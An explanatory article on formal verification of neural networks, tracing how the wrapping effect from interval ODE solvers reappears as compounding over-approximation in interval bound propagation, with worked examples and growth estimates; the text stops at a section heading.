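# The wrapping effect: why over-approximation compounds when neural network reachable sets are chained layer by layer

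## What is a layer-wise reachable set, and why cut a network in two?

Neural network verification means proving statements about a network's behaviour over a whole region of inputs. Running the network on samples can't do this, since even a small region holds infinitely many inputs. A verifier instead passes the whole region through the network as a set and checks the resulting set of outputs. The true sets are usually too complicated to store, so verifiers store larger, simpler sets that contain them. These larger sets can include values the network never produces.

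The networks are mostly feed-forward, so their layers form a chain without loops. Each layer multiplies an input vector z by a weight matrix W, adds a fixed vector b, and applies an activation function to every coordinate. The usual activation in verification work is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Such a layer computes ReLU(Wz + b), though the last layer often skips the ReLU.

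*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) defines the verification task using an input region X and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The verifier has to show that the network's output f(x) lies in Y for every x in X, which is called the input-output property. In the standard example, X contains every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount per pixel, and Y contains every output in which the correct label still has the highest score.

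The reachable set is the set of all values f(x) for x in X, and the property holds exactly when this set lies inside Y. Each hidden layer also has a reachable set. Layer 3's, for instance, is the set of all vectors that layer 3 can output when the input is in X. Layer-wise reachability means computing these sets in order, each from the one before. If every step is exact, the final set is the same as if it were computed exactly for the whole network at once.

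Exact reachable sets are hard to compute because some ReLU neurons, called unstable, have inputs that can be negative or positive on the region. Each unstable neuron divides the set into a part that passes through unchanged and a part that the ReLU sets to zero, so twenty of them can produce about a million pieces. The exact problem is NP-hard. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) reported that exact constraint-solving methods could handle around a hundred thousand ReLUs, and approximate methods up to a million neurons in more than thirty layers.

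The approximate methods compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains the whole reachable set and usually other points too. A method is sound if the set it computes always contains every reachable point. If every layer's step is sound, chaining the steps gives a sound result for the whole network.

If the computed set lies inside Y, the true set does too, because the computed set contains it, so the proof holds however loose the computation was. If part of the computed set lies outside Y, that part may consist entirely of points the network can never produce, so the verifier has to answer "unknown". The textbook gives an example with two classes. If the first class's score lies in [0.1, 0.2] and the second's in [0.3, 0.4], the second class always wins. If a looser computation widens the second interval to [0.15, 0.4], the intervals overlap and the check fails, even if the network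 classifies every input correctly.

Looseness can therefore prevent a proof but never produces a false one. The field's annual competition scores its entrants accordingly. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) list 10 points for a correct answer, nothing for "unknown" and minus 150 for a wrong answer.

### Boxes, zonotopes and polytopes

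A box is a product of intervals, one for each coordinate. In the plane, it is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. Storing a box takes only two numbers per neuron, but a box can't represent any relation between coordinates. For example, the two coordinates are always equal on the diagonal segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The smallest box containing that segment is the entire unit square, which includes (0, 1), where the coordinates differ by 1.

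A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of vectors, called generators, each multiplied by its own unknown number between −1 and 1 (a noise symbol). In the plane, moving a point back and forth along the first generator draws a segment. Moving that segment along the second generator sweeps out a parallelogram, and a third generator in a new direction makes a hexagon. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* gives the example (2 + ε₁, 3 + ε₁ + ε₂), with noise symbols ε₁ and ε₂, which is a parallelogram with corners (1, 1), (1, 3), (3, 5) and (3, 3). Because ε₁ appears in both coordinates, they tend to rise and fall together, and the zonotope preserves this dependence.

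A zonotope must be symmetric about its centre. In the plane, this means it looks the same after a half-turn, so its sides come in parallel pairs and it cannot be a triangle.

A polytope is a bounded set described by finitely many linear inequalities. In the plane, that means any convex polygon, including a triangle. Every box is a zonotope and every zonotope is a polytope, so using a more general shape can only tighten the fit, but it makes computation harder. To find the largest value of one coordinate, the verifier reads it directly from a box, computes a short sum over the generators of a zonotope, or solves a linear program for a polytope.

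Even a polytope must be convex, and ReLU can turn a convex set into a non-convex one. For example, ReLU maps the segment from (−1, 1) to (1, −1) to an L along the two axes. The smallest convex set that contains this L is a filled triangle.

These methods are all in current use. Of the tools that Kaulen and colleagues ranked in 2025, CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes, while nnenum and NNV use star sets, which generalize zonotopes by allowing any linear inequalities on the noise symbols. The winner, α,β-CROWN, bounds each output by linear functions and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too weak.

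### Cutting the network

A cut divides a network into an earlier part N₁ and a later part N₂, so that f(x) = N₂(N₁(x)). The verifier analyses the parts separately. All that needs to pass between them is a set of hidden-layer values, the interface set I, which the earlier part guarantees and the later part assumes. What justifies this is the assume-guarantee rule:

*If N₁ maps A into I, and N₂ maps I into G, then N₂ after N₁ maps A into G.*

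The proof is that for any x in A, N₁(x) is in I, so N₂(N₁(x)) is in G. With more cuts, the same argument applies to each part of the network in turn.

Computer scientists have used this rule to reason about ordinary programs for more than four decades, much longer than they have applied it to neural networks. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposed it for systems that combine neural networks with conventional components, and named finding suitable assumptions as the main difficulty. For a network cut in two, the difficulty is choosing I, which must be large enough to contain everything that N₁ produces from A and small enough that N₂ sends all of it into G.

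If the property is true, the exact reachable set of N₁ contains every output N₁ can produce from the input set, and N₂ maps all of it to outputs that satisfy the property. Cutting the network therefore loses no precision by itself. The loss comes from re-abstraction, which means replacing the set computed at the cut with a simpler shape that contains it. Even when the property is true, there may be no box that meets both requirements.

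People often cut a network because the whole network doesn't fit in memory, and cutting it lets them verify one piece at a time. Fast verifiers run on graphics cards, and the largest card available at the 2025 competition had 24 gigabytes of memory. Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025), who built a verifier called CoVeNN around cuts, report in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* that two leading verifiers ran out of memory on a 24-gigabyte card once an image classifier had more than nine residual blocks, each made of three convolutional layers.

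The same pressure is worse on Ising machines, devices that search for the best setting of many two-valued units called spins. In *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use one spin per ReLU neuron, or 96 for a small digit classifier with hidden layers of 64 and 32. To fit deeper networks, they propose cutting the network in two, so that an ordinary computer encloses the output of the early layers in a box and the Ising machine handles only the later layers. They state that this keeps soundness but gives up completeness, the guarantee of always reaching a correct yes or no.

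A second reason to cut the network is to reuse proofs. One image can require hundreds of queries, say one for each set of pixels that an attacker might alter. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) introduced the idea of storing a template, a hidden-layer set that a verifier has already proved safe for all the remaining layers. If a later query's set at that layer fits inside the template, that query is also proved safe, and the verifier can skip the remaining layers. This is the assume-guarantee rule with I fixed in advance and the second half proved once.

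*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple model of how much work this saves. If a fraction ρ of the queries fit a template at layer k of an L-layer network, the saving is ρ(L − k)/L of the work, minus the work of making and checking templates. For example, if 70% of queries fit a template at layer 2 of 7, the saving would be half the work before subtracting that overhead.

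In their experiments the fraction varied widely between networks, and for some networks reuse was very unlikely to help. Their tool, which chooses the layers automatically and drops templates where they look useless, ran on average 1.13 times as fast as an earlier template method. The gain is modest because of the same constraint on I. A template that covers many queries includes every neuron that is unstable for any of them, and too many unstable neurons make the template too loose to prove anything through the later layers.

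Some systems are already divided because different people built the parts. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) describes a warehouse robot with separate components for perception, localization, planning, control and actuation, and notes that such components often come from different suppliers, who work to written specifications. A controller can meet its own requirements and still break an assumption that a neighbouring component relies on, so the assumptions need to be written down and checked. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a procedure for this, which verifies each component locally and then checks that one component's guarantee satisfies the next one's assumption.

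This last case is the most restrictive. A verifier that cuts a network to save memory still has access to both halves, and could in principle carry extra information from one to the other. A supplier's specification can easily include upper and lower limits on an output, but it's harder to include formulas written in terms of the hidden neurons of another company's network.

### A network small enough to work by hand

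Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, so the input region is a square of side 2 centred on the origin. The first layer computes h = ReLU(Wx), where W is the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). The second layer computes y = Wh, without a ReLU. We cut the network between the two layers, at h.

Before the ReLU, the two hidden values are a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂. The matrix maps the square to a larger diamond, |a| + |b| ≤ 2, with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2).

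The ReLU then does something different to each quarter of the diamond:

- Where a and b are both positive, nothing changes. This quarter is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2).
- Where a is positive and b negative, b becomes zero, and the quarter collapses onto the triangle's bottom edge.
- Where a is negative and b positive, the quarter collapses onto the left edge.
- Where both are negative, everything lands on (0, 0).

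The collapsed pieces all lie within the triangle, so the set of possible values of h is exactly the triangle, given by h₁ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ 0 and h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2. The last inequality means that h₁ and h₂ can't both be large, since h₁ reaches 2 only at the input (1, 1) and h₂ reaches 2 only at (1, −1).

The outputs are y₁ = h₁ + h₂ and y₂ = h₁ − h₂. The triangle's corners map to (0, 0), (2, 2) and (2, −2), and the exact output set is the triangle with these corners. So y₁ ranges over exactly [0, 2] and y₂ over exactly [−2, 2].

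Suppose someone wants to prove that y₁ never exceeds 3. The proof is immediate if the interface set is the exact triangle, but the triangle is neither a box nor a zonotope. The smallest box around it has a corner at (2, 2), a hidden vector that no permitted input produces, and the second layer maps that corner to y₁ = 4. A verifier that passes this box to the second layer has to return "unknown", even though the bound holds. How much is lost when h is passed on as a simpler shape, and what happens to that loss over many layers and cuts?

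## What is the wrapping effect, and where was it first met?

The loss at the cut in that small network also appeared in the 1960s, when mathematicians tried to compute guaranteed bounds on the solutions of differential equations. They too passed a set of possible values through a long chain of maps and put a simple shape around the set at every step. The excess from each enclosure went into the next map and grew there, and this growth is called the wrapping effect. *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005) credits Ramon Moore with observing it first, in 1965.

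A differential equation gives the rate at which some quantities change, and solving it means finding their later values. If the starting values are known only to lie in a box, the solver has to track every solution that starts there. Moore's method divides time into short steps. In each step it finds a rough box that holds all the solutions throughout the step, then uses that box to bound the error of a polynomial approximation, which gives a tighter box for the end of the step. The next step starts from the whole of this new box, including corners that no solution from the original box reaches, so the method also has to enclose the solutions that start from those corners.

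Wrapping remains a central problem for guaranteed solvers. Zhang and Yap (2025) observe in *A Novel Approach to Initial Value Problems* that all such solvers seem to alternate between two subroutines, as Moore's did, and that experts have been trying to reduce wrapping since Moore pointed it out.

### A rotating square

Moore's example is the pair of equations u₁′ = u₂ and u₂′ = −u₁. Every solution circles the origin at constant speed, so a square of starting values rotates without changing shape or size. Suppose the square's sides are 0.1 long and initially parallel to the axes, and each time step turns it by 45 degrees.

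After one step, the square stands on a corner with its diagonals along the axes. A diagonal is √2 times as long as a side, so the smallest box around the square has sides of about 0.14. The second step turns this whole box by 45 degrees, and the box around the result has sides of 0.2. After n steps, the width is (√2)ⁿ times the original. Eight steps bring the true square back to where it started, still 0.1 wide, while the computed box is 1.6 wide. After ten revolutions, the box is about a trillion times as wide as the square.

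Taking smaller steps makes the result less accurate here, although it usually improves a numerical solution. *Taylor forms* (Neumaier, 2002) shows that wrapping a rotation by an angle α multiplies the width by cos α + sin α (for angles up to 90 degrees). One full revolution in n equal steps therefore multiplies the width by (cos(2π/n) + sin(2π/n))ⁿ.

| Steps per revolution | Growth per step | Growth per revolution |
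|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1.414 | 16 |
| 12 | 1.366 | 42 |
| 36 | 1.158 | 199 |
| 360 | 1.017 | 480 |

Four steps add no excess width, because a quarter turn maps a square with sides parallel to the axes onto another such square. Beyond eight steps, each step adds less excess, but the total keeps rising. When the angle α = 2π/n is small, cos α is close to 1 and sin α is close to α, so each step multiplies the width by about 1 + 2π/n. The n-th power of that number tends to e^(2π), or about 535, as n grows. Halving the step roughly halves the excess per step but doubles the number of steps, so smaller steps don't eliminate the excess.

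### Why the widths follow |A|

The rotation is one case of a general rule about repeated affine maps x ↦ Ax + b. Each output coordinate is a sum of terms Aᵢⱼxⱼ plus a constant. When each xⱼ ranges over its own interval, the width of the output interval is the sum of the terms' widths, whatever the signs of the coefficients. One interval step therefore multiplies the vector of widths by |A|, the matrix of absolute values of A's entries, and t steps multiply it by |A|ᵗ.

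The tightest box around the true set after t steps has widths given by |Aᵗ|, where positive and negative terms cancel during the matrix multiplication, before the absolute values are taken. Nothing can cancel in |A|ᵗ, because it takes absolute values before multiplying at every step. For the 45-degree rotation, A⁸ is the identity matrix, while every entry of |A|⁸ is 8. Each new width is then 8 times the sum of the two old widths, which gives the factor of 16.

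The long-run growth per step is the matrix's spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If A has a spectral radius below 1, the exact iteration converges, but *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) points out that the interval version may diverge when the spectral radius of |A| is above 1. For example, a 45-degree turn that also shrinks everything by a tenth has a spectral radius of 0.9, while that of |A| is 0.9 × √2, or about 1.27. After fifty steps, the true square has shrunk to about half a percent of its original width, but the computed box is more than 170,000 times as wide as at the start.

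Wrapping can also ruin a computation that starts from exact data, because rounding introduces narrow intervals that wrapping then widens. Neumaier analyses a system near an unstable equilibrium, where each time step applies the matrix with rows (6.2, −3.8) and (6.3, −3.7). Its eigenvalues are 2 and ½, so a true disturbance roughly doubles per step. The absolute values in each row sum to 10, so an interval grows tenfold. After fifteen steps, a true disturbance of 10⁻¹⁵ is still smaller than 10⁻⁹, but an interval that started 10⁻¹⁵ wide is about 1 wide.

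For affine maps, multiplying several matrices together before applying them to a box can reduce the loss. Eight 45-degree rotations multiply to the identity, which leaves the box unchanged. More generally, when k maps are applied at once, the growth per step approaches the spectral radius of A itself as k increases, so for any convergent iteration some k makes the initial widths shrink. This works only when the steps are affine, and a neural network applies ReLUs between the matrices.

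The wrapping effect also occurs with shapes other than boxes. Kühn (1998), in *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect*, considers enclosures by balls of any fixed norm, which include discs as well as squares. If T is the linear map and ‖T‖ is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector in that norm, the enclosure after n steps is ‖T‖ⁿ/‖Tⁿ‖ times as large as the smallest ball that would do. Which shape gives the tightest enclosure depends on the maps. Discs add no excess under rotations, but the map that sends (x, y) to (2y, x/2) turns a disc into an ellipse twice as long. An enclosing disc therefore doubles its radius at every step, even though applying the map twice returns every point to where it started. Boxes add no excess under this map because it sends boxes to boxes.

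### Wrapping and the dependency problem

Interval analysts distinguish wrapping from the dependency problem, another source of over-approximation. The dependency problem arises when a variable occurs several times in an expression and the computation treats each occurrence as independent. Neher and colleagues give a small example of both wrapping and dependency.

The expression x/(1 + x), with x between 1 and 2, shows the dependency problem. Its true range is [1/2, 2/3], but interval arithmetic divides [1, 2] by [2, 3] and gets [1/3, 1], which is four times as wide. The lower end, 1/3, would require x = 1 in the numerator and x = 2 in the denominator. Rewriting the expression as 1 − 1/(1 + x) leaves only one x, and interval arithmetic then gives the exact range. The expression has only one output, so the shape of the enclosure can't cause the extra width.

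Wrapping occurs, for example, when we start with the square where x and y are both in [0, √2] and compute u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (y − x)/√2. Each formula uses each variable once, so interval arithmetic finds the exact range of each output, [0, 2] for u and [−1, 1] for v. But the pairs (u, v) form a tilted square, and the box around it has twice the area. The excess comes from storing the pair as a box, and rewriting the formulas can't remove it because each range is already exact.

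The two problems coincide at the next step. Suppose it computes u − v, which always equals √2·x and so lies in [0, 2]. A computation that has kept only the box subtracts [−1, 1] from [0, 2] and gets [−1, 3]. Written in terms of x and y, u − v contains each variable twice, and the computation let the occurrences vary separately. Neumaier accordingly classes wrapping as a special form of dependence, the form that builds up through long sequences of nested operations. This view seems the most useful because it suggests two kinds of remedy: finding a shape that fits the set better, or recording how the current values depend on earlier ones.

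### Carrying a parallelogram along

The oldest classical remedy stores the set as c + Br, where c is a centre, B is a square matrix and r ranges over a box. This set is a parallelogram in the plane and a parallelepiped in higher dimensions, with edges along the columns of B. In neural network terms, it is a zonotope with as many generators as dimensions.

Each step of the parallelepiped method has two parts:

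1. Apply the linear map T by replacing B with TB and leaving r alone. A linear map sends parallelograms to parallelograms, so this is exact.
2. Add the step's new errors, from rounding and from cutting off the polynomial. These form a small box. A parallelogram plus a box is usually not a parallelogram, so the method enlarges r until the parallelogram covers the sum.

This works very well on Moore's rotating square, because the main set never needs enclosing in a new shape and only the tiny error boxes add any excess.

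The parallelogram can become very long and thin. Neumaier's matrix, with eigenvalues 2 and ½, stretches one direction and squeezes another, so repeated steps turn both edges towards the stretched direction. After j steps the parallelogram is about 2ʲ times as long as at the start and 2ʲ times as thin. A square error box doesn't fit inside it, so the method has to enlarge r by about 2ʲ times the size of the error. The matrix B then stretches that enlargement by another 2ʲ. The bound on the errors therefore grows about fourfold per step, which is better than the tenfold growth with boxes but still far above the true doubling.

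The method also needs the inverse of B, and a computer can't find a guaranteed inverse once the sliver is thin enough. Neher and colleagues report that the method works well only when all the eigenvalues of T have the same magnitude, and they call its breakdown "a rule rather than an exception". Equal magnitudes don't guarantee success, because a repeated shear, which slants a square into a parallelogram, also brings the edges ever closer to parallel.

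### Lohner's moving axes

In the 1980s Rudolf Lohner found a way to prevent slivers, which was to insist that the axes stay at right angles. The method is known as the QR method, after the matrix factorization it uses. In the plane, one step goes as follows:

1. Apply T to the current rectangle, which gives a parallelogram.
2. Point a new first axis along the parallelogram's longest edge, and put the second axis at a right angle to it.
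3. Enclose the parallelogram in a rectangle with these axes.
4. Express the new error box in the same axes and add it.

The method writes TB as QR, where Q has perpendicular columns of length 1 and R has zeros below its diagonal. It keeps Q as the new B and applies R to the box r. The inverse of Q is its transpose, so the numerical breakdown no longer occurs. A rotation maps rectangles to rectangles, and the axes turn with it, so Moore's example causes no loss beyond the small errors. However, step 3 wraps the main set again, which the parallelepiped method avoided.

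This drawback is usually minor. The interval widths now depend on |R| instead of |T|. In *Some Recent Advances in Validated Methods for IVP's for ODE's*, Nedialkov and Jackson (2001) noticed that repeating the factorization with a fixed T is a standard algorithm for computing eigenvalues. As the algorithm runs, the axes settle into directions determined by T. If the eigenvalues of T all have different magnitudes, the spectral radius of |R| tends to that of T, so the intervals eventually grow at the true rate. For Neumaier's matrix, the widths then double at each step, whereas they grow fourfold with parallelograms and tenfold with boxes. The guarantee is weaker when a pair of complex eigenvalues dominates, although in their examples the error was normally not much bigger than that of an ordinary solver without guaranteed bounds. In a companion paper, *A New Perspective on the Wrapping Effect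 in Interval Methods*, they conclude that reducing wrapping amounts to finding a more stable numerical scheme, which can replace a good deal of complicated geometry.

Neumaier reports that when Lohner's program was run on a stable system of two linear equations, the first coordinate's interval was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ wide after 160 steps and stayed that wide up to a hundred times that length of simulated time. Nedialkov, Jackson and Neher (2016), in *On the Blunting Method in Verified Integration of ODEs*, still called QR the most successful general scheme for reducing wrapping. They compared it with "blunting", a later compromise that keeps the parallelogram but widens its sharp angles, and found that under certain conditions the excess spreads similarly in both.

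### Kühn's counterexample

The favourable analysis of QR assumes that every step applies the same map. Kühn found a cycle of six different maps of the plane on which the method's overestimation grows exponentially: a horizontal shear taking (x, y) to (x + y, y), its inverse, a horizontal stretch by 2, a vertical shear taking (x, y) to (x, x + y), its inverse, and a horizontal squeeze by 2. Applying all six returns every point to where it started, so the true set is unchanged after each cycle.

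Suppose the initial set is a square of side 2 centred on the origin. The horizontal shear turns it into a parallelogram whose longest edge points along the diagonal, so QR encloses it in a long rectangle tilted at 45 degrees. The inverse shear would have restored the original square exactly, but it is applied to the tilted rectangle and produces another parallelogram. QR encloses this one in an upright rectangle 2 wide and 4 high, which the horizontal stretch makes a square of side 4. The vertical shear and its inverse then double the width in the same way, giving a rectangle 8 wide and 4 high, and the squeeze makes it a square of side 4. The side has doubled in six steps, and after 1,000 steps it is too long by a factor of about 10⁵⁰.

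The plain parallelepiped method has no difficulty here. Its matrix B returns to the identity after every cycle, and the parallelepiped never becomes thin. The two methods therefore have different weaknesses, and if a solver's method is chosen in advance, the other method would be much better on some sequences of maps.

### Zonotopes with a budget

Kühn's remedy was to allow more generators than dimensions. A linear map acts on a zonotope by acting on each generator, and adding an error box adds one new generator per dimension. Both operations are exact. But the number of generators grows at every step, so the total work for n steps grows like n². At some point the method has to replace several generators with a box that encloses their sum, which reintroduces wrapping.

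To choose which generators to replace, Kühn groups them into m blocks, each with as many generators as there are dimensions. His rule, the cascade reduction, keeps the blocks unequal in size. If the method simply boxed the smallest block every time, two blocks of similar size would each be boxed about every second step, and the excess would still grow exponentially. Under the cascade reduction, new errors go into a small block, which the method boxes repeatedly. This adds little excess, because the excess is proportional to the size of what is boxed. When the small block has grown as large as the next one, the method merges the two and restarts the small block from zero, so large blocks go through most steps without being boxed.

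Kühn proved that the excess after n steps is then at most a constant times exp(c·n^(1/m)), provided the new errors stay bounded and no run of consecutive maps stretches anything by more than some fixed factor. With one block, the bound grows exponentially, as it does for boxes, but with two the exponent grows only as the square root of n. At n = 1,000, n^(1/m) is about 32 for two blocks, 10 for three and 2 for ten, though the constants also change with m. The storage and the work per step are proportional to m, and Kühn suggests values of m between 3 and 15.

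Kühn tested the method on the six-map cycle, starting from a square of radius 10⁻¹⁰ and adding an error of the same size at each step. With ten blocks, the enclosure showed no visible excess during 1,000 steps, and its radius grew roughly linearly, by as much as the added errors made unavoidable. Neumaier reviewed the available techniques for reducing wrapping and judged Kühn's zonotopes the most promising.

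The bound compares the reduced zonotope with the one that would have kept every generator, so it leaves out the errors that the method adds on nonlinear problems when it replaces a curved map with a linear one. Those errors can depend on the size of the set. In Kühn's test on the Hénon map, a standard nonlinear map of the plane, they grow with the square of the enclosure's radius. With a starting radius of 10⁻¹⁴ and fifteen blocks, the method completed more than 33,000 iterations. A wide starting set produces large linearization errors from the first step, and extra blocks carry those errors forward accurately but don't reduce them.

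## How fast do layer-by-layer boxes grow with depth?

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the neural network verifier that needs the least computation. It puts a new box around the set after every layer and passes only that box to the next layer, much as Moore's method for differential equations draws a new box after every step. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) reports that IBP takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network, which makes it usable on networks too large for tighter methods.

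IBP describes each box by its centre c and its radius r, a vector that holds half the box's width in each coordinate. Two rules carry the box through a layer:

- For a linear step z ↦ Wz + b, the new centre is Wc + b and the new radius is |W|r, where |W| is the matrix of absolute values of W's entries.
- For a ReLU, the new lower and upper ends are the ReLU of the old ones, so [−2, 3] becomes [0, 3].

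The linear rule is the one given earlier for widths under an affine map, and the ReLU rule works because the ReLU never decreases. Each rule gives the smallest box containing the image of its input box, so over-approximation arises only when the next layer takes that whole box as its input. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) lists the wrapping effect as IBP's main weakness.

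### How signs cancel

For a network without ReLUs, a formula gives the loss exactly. Suppose the network has L layers with matrices W₁, …, W_L, and every input can move by up to ε in either direction. The whole network is then a single linear map with matrix W_L⋯W₁. One application of the linear rule gives the smallest output box, whose radius is

|W_L ⋯ W₁| ε,

where ε stands for the vector with that number in every entry. IBP applies the rule L times instead and gets

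|W_L| ⋯ |W₁| ε

around the same centre. This comparison is the starting point of *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023). It extends the earlier comparison of |Aᵗ| with |A|ᵗ, for one map applied t times, to layers with different matrices and sizes.

The difference comes from cancellation between paths through the network. A path runs from one input to one output through one neuron in each hidden layer, and it contributes the product of the weights along it. Each entry of W_L⋯W₁ is the sum of these products over all paths between one input and one output. Positive and negative products partly cancel in this sum, but IBP adds up their absolute values.

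In the small network, both layers use the matrix W with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and both inputs lie in [−1, 1]. Without the ReLU, W times W is twice the identity matrix, so y = 2x and each output ranges over exactly [−2, 2]. IBP computes a radius of 2 for each hidden value and then 4 for each output, giving [−4, 4]. Two paths lead from x₂ to y₁, one through the first hidden neuron with product 1 and one through the second with product −1. These products cancel, so y₁ doesn't depend on x₂, but IBP adds their absolute values and gets 2.

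With the ReLU restored, IBP computes [−2, 2] for each hidden value before the ReLU and [0, 2] after it. This is the box whose unreachable corner (2, 2) gave y₁ in [0, 4] instead of [0, 2]. The same box gives the exact range for y₂, [−2, 2], because the extremes occur at (2, 0) and (0, 2), which the network can reach.

Multiplying matrices first, which reduced the over-approximation for repeated affine maps, still helps wherever no ReLU separates them. Suppose we want to prove that y₁ is never less than y₂. Subtracting the two output intervals puts y₁ − y₂ in [−2, 6], which includes negative values and so doesn't prove it. If we instead combine the subtraction with the last layer, we get y₁ − y₂ = 2h₂. Since h₂ lies in [0, 2], the difference lies in [0, 4], which proves the property. Gowal and colleagues routinely merge the last linear layer with the property in this way.

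IBP loses no precision on a two-layer linear network exactly when, for each pair of an input and an output, no two paths between them have weight products of opposite sign. Non-negative weights guarantee this, but they severely limit what a network can compute. Weights of mixed sign can also meet the condition, but Mao and colleagues show that when they do, and no weight or entry of the product matrix is zero, the signs in one row and one column of that matrix determine all the others. With ten inputs and ten outputs, that leaves only 19 of the 100 signs free.

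The same authors measure the loss by propagation tightness, the width of the smallest correct output box divided by the width of the layer-by-layer box. A tightness of 1 means no loss, and 0.01 means the layer-by-layer box is 100 times as wide as necessary. In the small network without the ReLU, both outputs have tightness ½.

The smallest box is a good standard of comparison for classifiers. If the network's outputs are each wrong class's score minus the right class's score, the classification is always correct exactly when every upper bound of the smallest box is negative. In an example by Mao and colleagues, the largest possible difference is −0.3, so the classification is always correct, but IBP gives an upper bound of 0.6 and can't prove it.

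### Random orthogonal layers

How much cancellation IBP misses depends on the weights, and is practical to calculate when they are random. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects space without changing lengths, so a chain of orthogonal layers never enlarges the true set. *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) calculates the effect of IBP on such a chain.

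Each row of a random n × n orthogonal matrix is a random vector of length 1. Its squared entries add up to 1, so a typical entry has size about 1/√n, and for large n the average absolute value is close to √(2/π)/√n. The linear rule multiplies the radius by the sum of the n absolute values in the row, which is about

n × √(2/π)/√n = √(2n/π).

For n = 100, this is about 8. The sum is at most √n for a vector of length 1, so the factor by which a random orthogonal layer widens the box is about 80% of the largest possible. In the plane, the 45-degree rotation reaches the maximum, √2.

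For a single layer, this growth is unavoidable with boxes, because the turned cube really does extend that far along each axis. But several random orthogonal layers in a row multiply to another random orthogonal matrix. The smallest box around the final set is therefore still only about √(2n/π) times as wide as the original, however many layers there are. IBP multiplies the width by √(2n/π) at every layer, so after k layers its box is too wide by a factor of about

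(√(2n/π))^(k−1).

With five layers of 100 neurons each, the IBP box is more than 32,000 times as wide as the input box. A box 8 times as wide as the input box would be enough, so the IBP box is about 4,050 times as wide as it needs to be.

| Neurons per layer | 2 layers | 5 layers | 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 41 | 4,100 |
| 100 | 8 | 4,050 | 130 million |
| 1,000 | 25 | 405,000 | 4 trillion |

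Each entry is the factor by which the IBP box is too wide under this approximation. The factor grows exponentially with depth, and the number of neurons per layer determines the base. It grows much faster than for a rotating square, where the base is at most √2, because a wide layer has many more terms that could have cancelled.

Boxes also grow in a network that reproduces its data perfectly. Mao and colleagues analyse a linear network whose data lie in a random k-dimensional subspace of a much larger space. The network compresses each point to k numbers and then restores it. For k = 100, the smallest box around the restored set is about 8 times as wide as the input box, because the input box also contains points outside the subspace. IBP also puts a box around the compressed set, which makes its final box about 64 times as wide as the input box.

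Krukowski and colleagues also found severe growth in trained networks, whose weights are neither random nor orthogonal. They tested image classifiers at points near the boundary between two classes. Even for fairly modest changes to the input, IBP's bounds on the class probabilities spanned the full range from 0 to 1, while affine arithmetic, which keeps linear formulas for the neurons, still gave useful bounds.

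### Independent Gaussian weights

Networks often start training with independent random weights. Mao and colleagues derive the tightness exactly for a two-layer linear network with zero-mean Gaussian weights.

With n hidden neurons, each entry of W₂W₁ is a sum of n products, one for each path, and each product is equally likely to be positive or negative. The sum behaves like a random walk with n steps, which typically ends only about √n steps from its start. IBP adds the lengths of all n steps, so its box is too wide by a factor that grows like √n, and the tightness falls like 1/√n.

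To get the constant, take weights with standard deviation 1. The average absolute value of a weight is √(2/π), so the average absolute value of a product is 2/π, and IBP's sum is on average 2n/π. The true sum has a standard deviation of √n and an average absolute value of about √(2n/π). Dividing the second by the first gives a tightness of about √(π/(2n)). The exact formula is

τ(n) = √π · Γ((n+1)/2) / (n · Γ(n/2)),

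where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. (Here τ is the ratio of the two average widths, which can differ slightly from the average of the ratios.) For n = 500, the tightness is 0.056, so two layers are enough to make the box about 18 times too wide. For wide layers, this is the same loss as for two orthogonal layers.

For L layers, Mao and colleagues prove that the tightness is at most

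τ(n)^⌊L/2⌋,

where n is now the size of the smallest hidden layer and ⌊L/2⌋ is L/2 rounded down. The proof groups the layers into pairs. Each pair loses at least a factor of τ(n), and since the pairs have independent weights, the factors multiply. With ten layers and 500 neurons in each hidden layer, the IBP box is at least 1.8 million times too wide.

This bound is conservative because it omits the loss between one pair and the next. For five layers of 100 neurons, it guarantees only that the box is at least 64 times too wide. Counting paths gives a much larger estimate. There are 100⁴, or 100 million, paths from each input to each output. Different paths share some weights, but the products of weights along them are uncorrelated, so the sum of these products grows only like the square root of the number of paths, here 10,000. IBP instead adds the absolute values of all 100 million products.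 After correcting for the average size of Gaussian weights, the IBP box is about 4,050 times too wide, as it is for orthogonal layers. The argument is approximate and assumes wide layers, but it suggests that each additional layer loses nearly as much as each pair in the proof.

In the current version of their paper, Mao and colleagues have formalized all the theorems and proofs in Lean, a computer proof checker.

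### What ReLUs change

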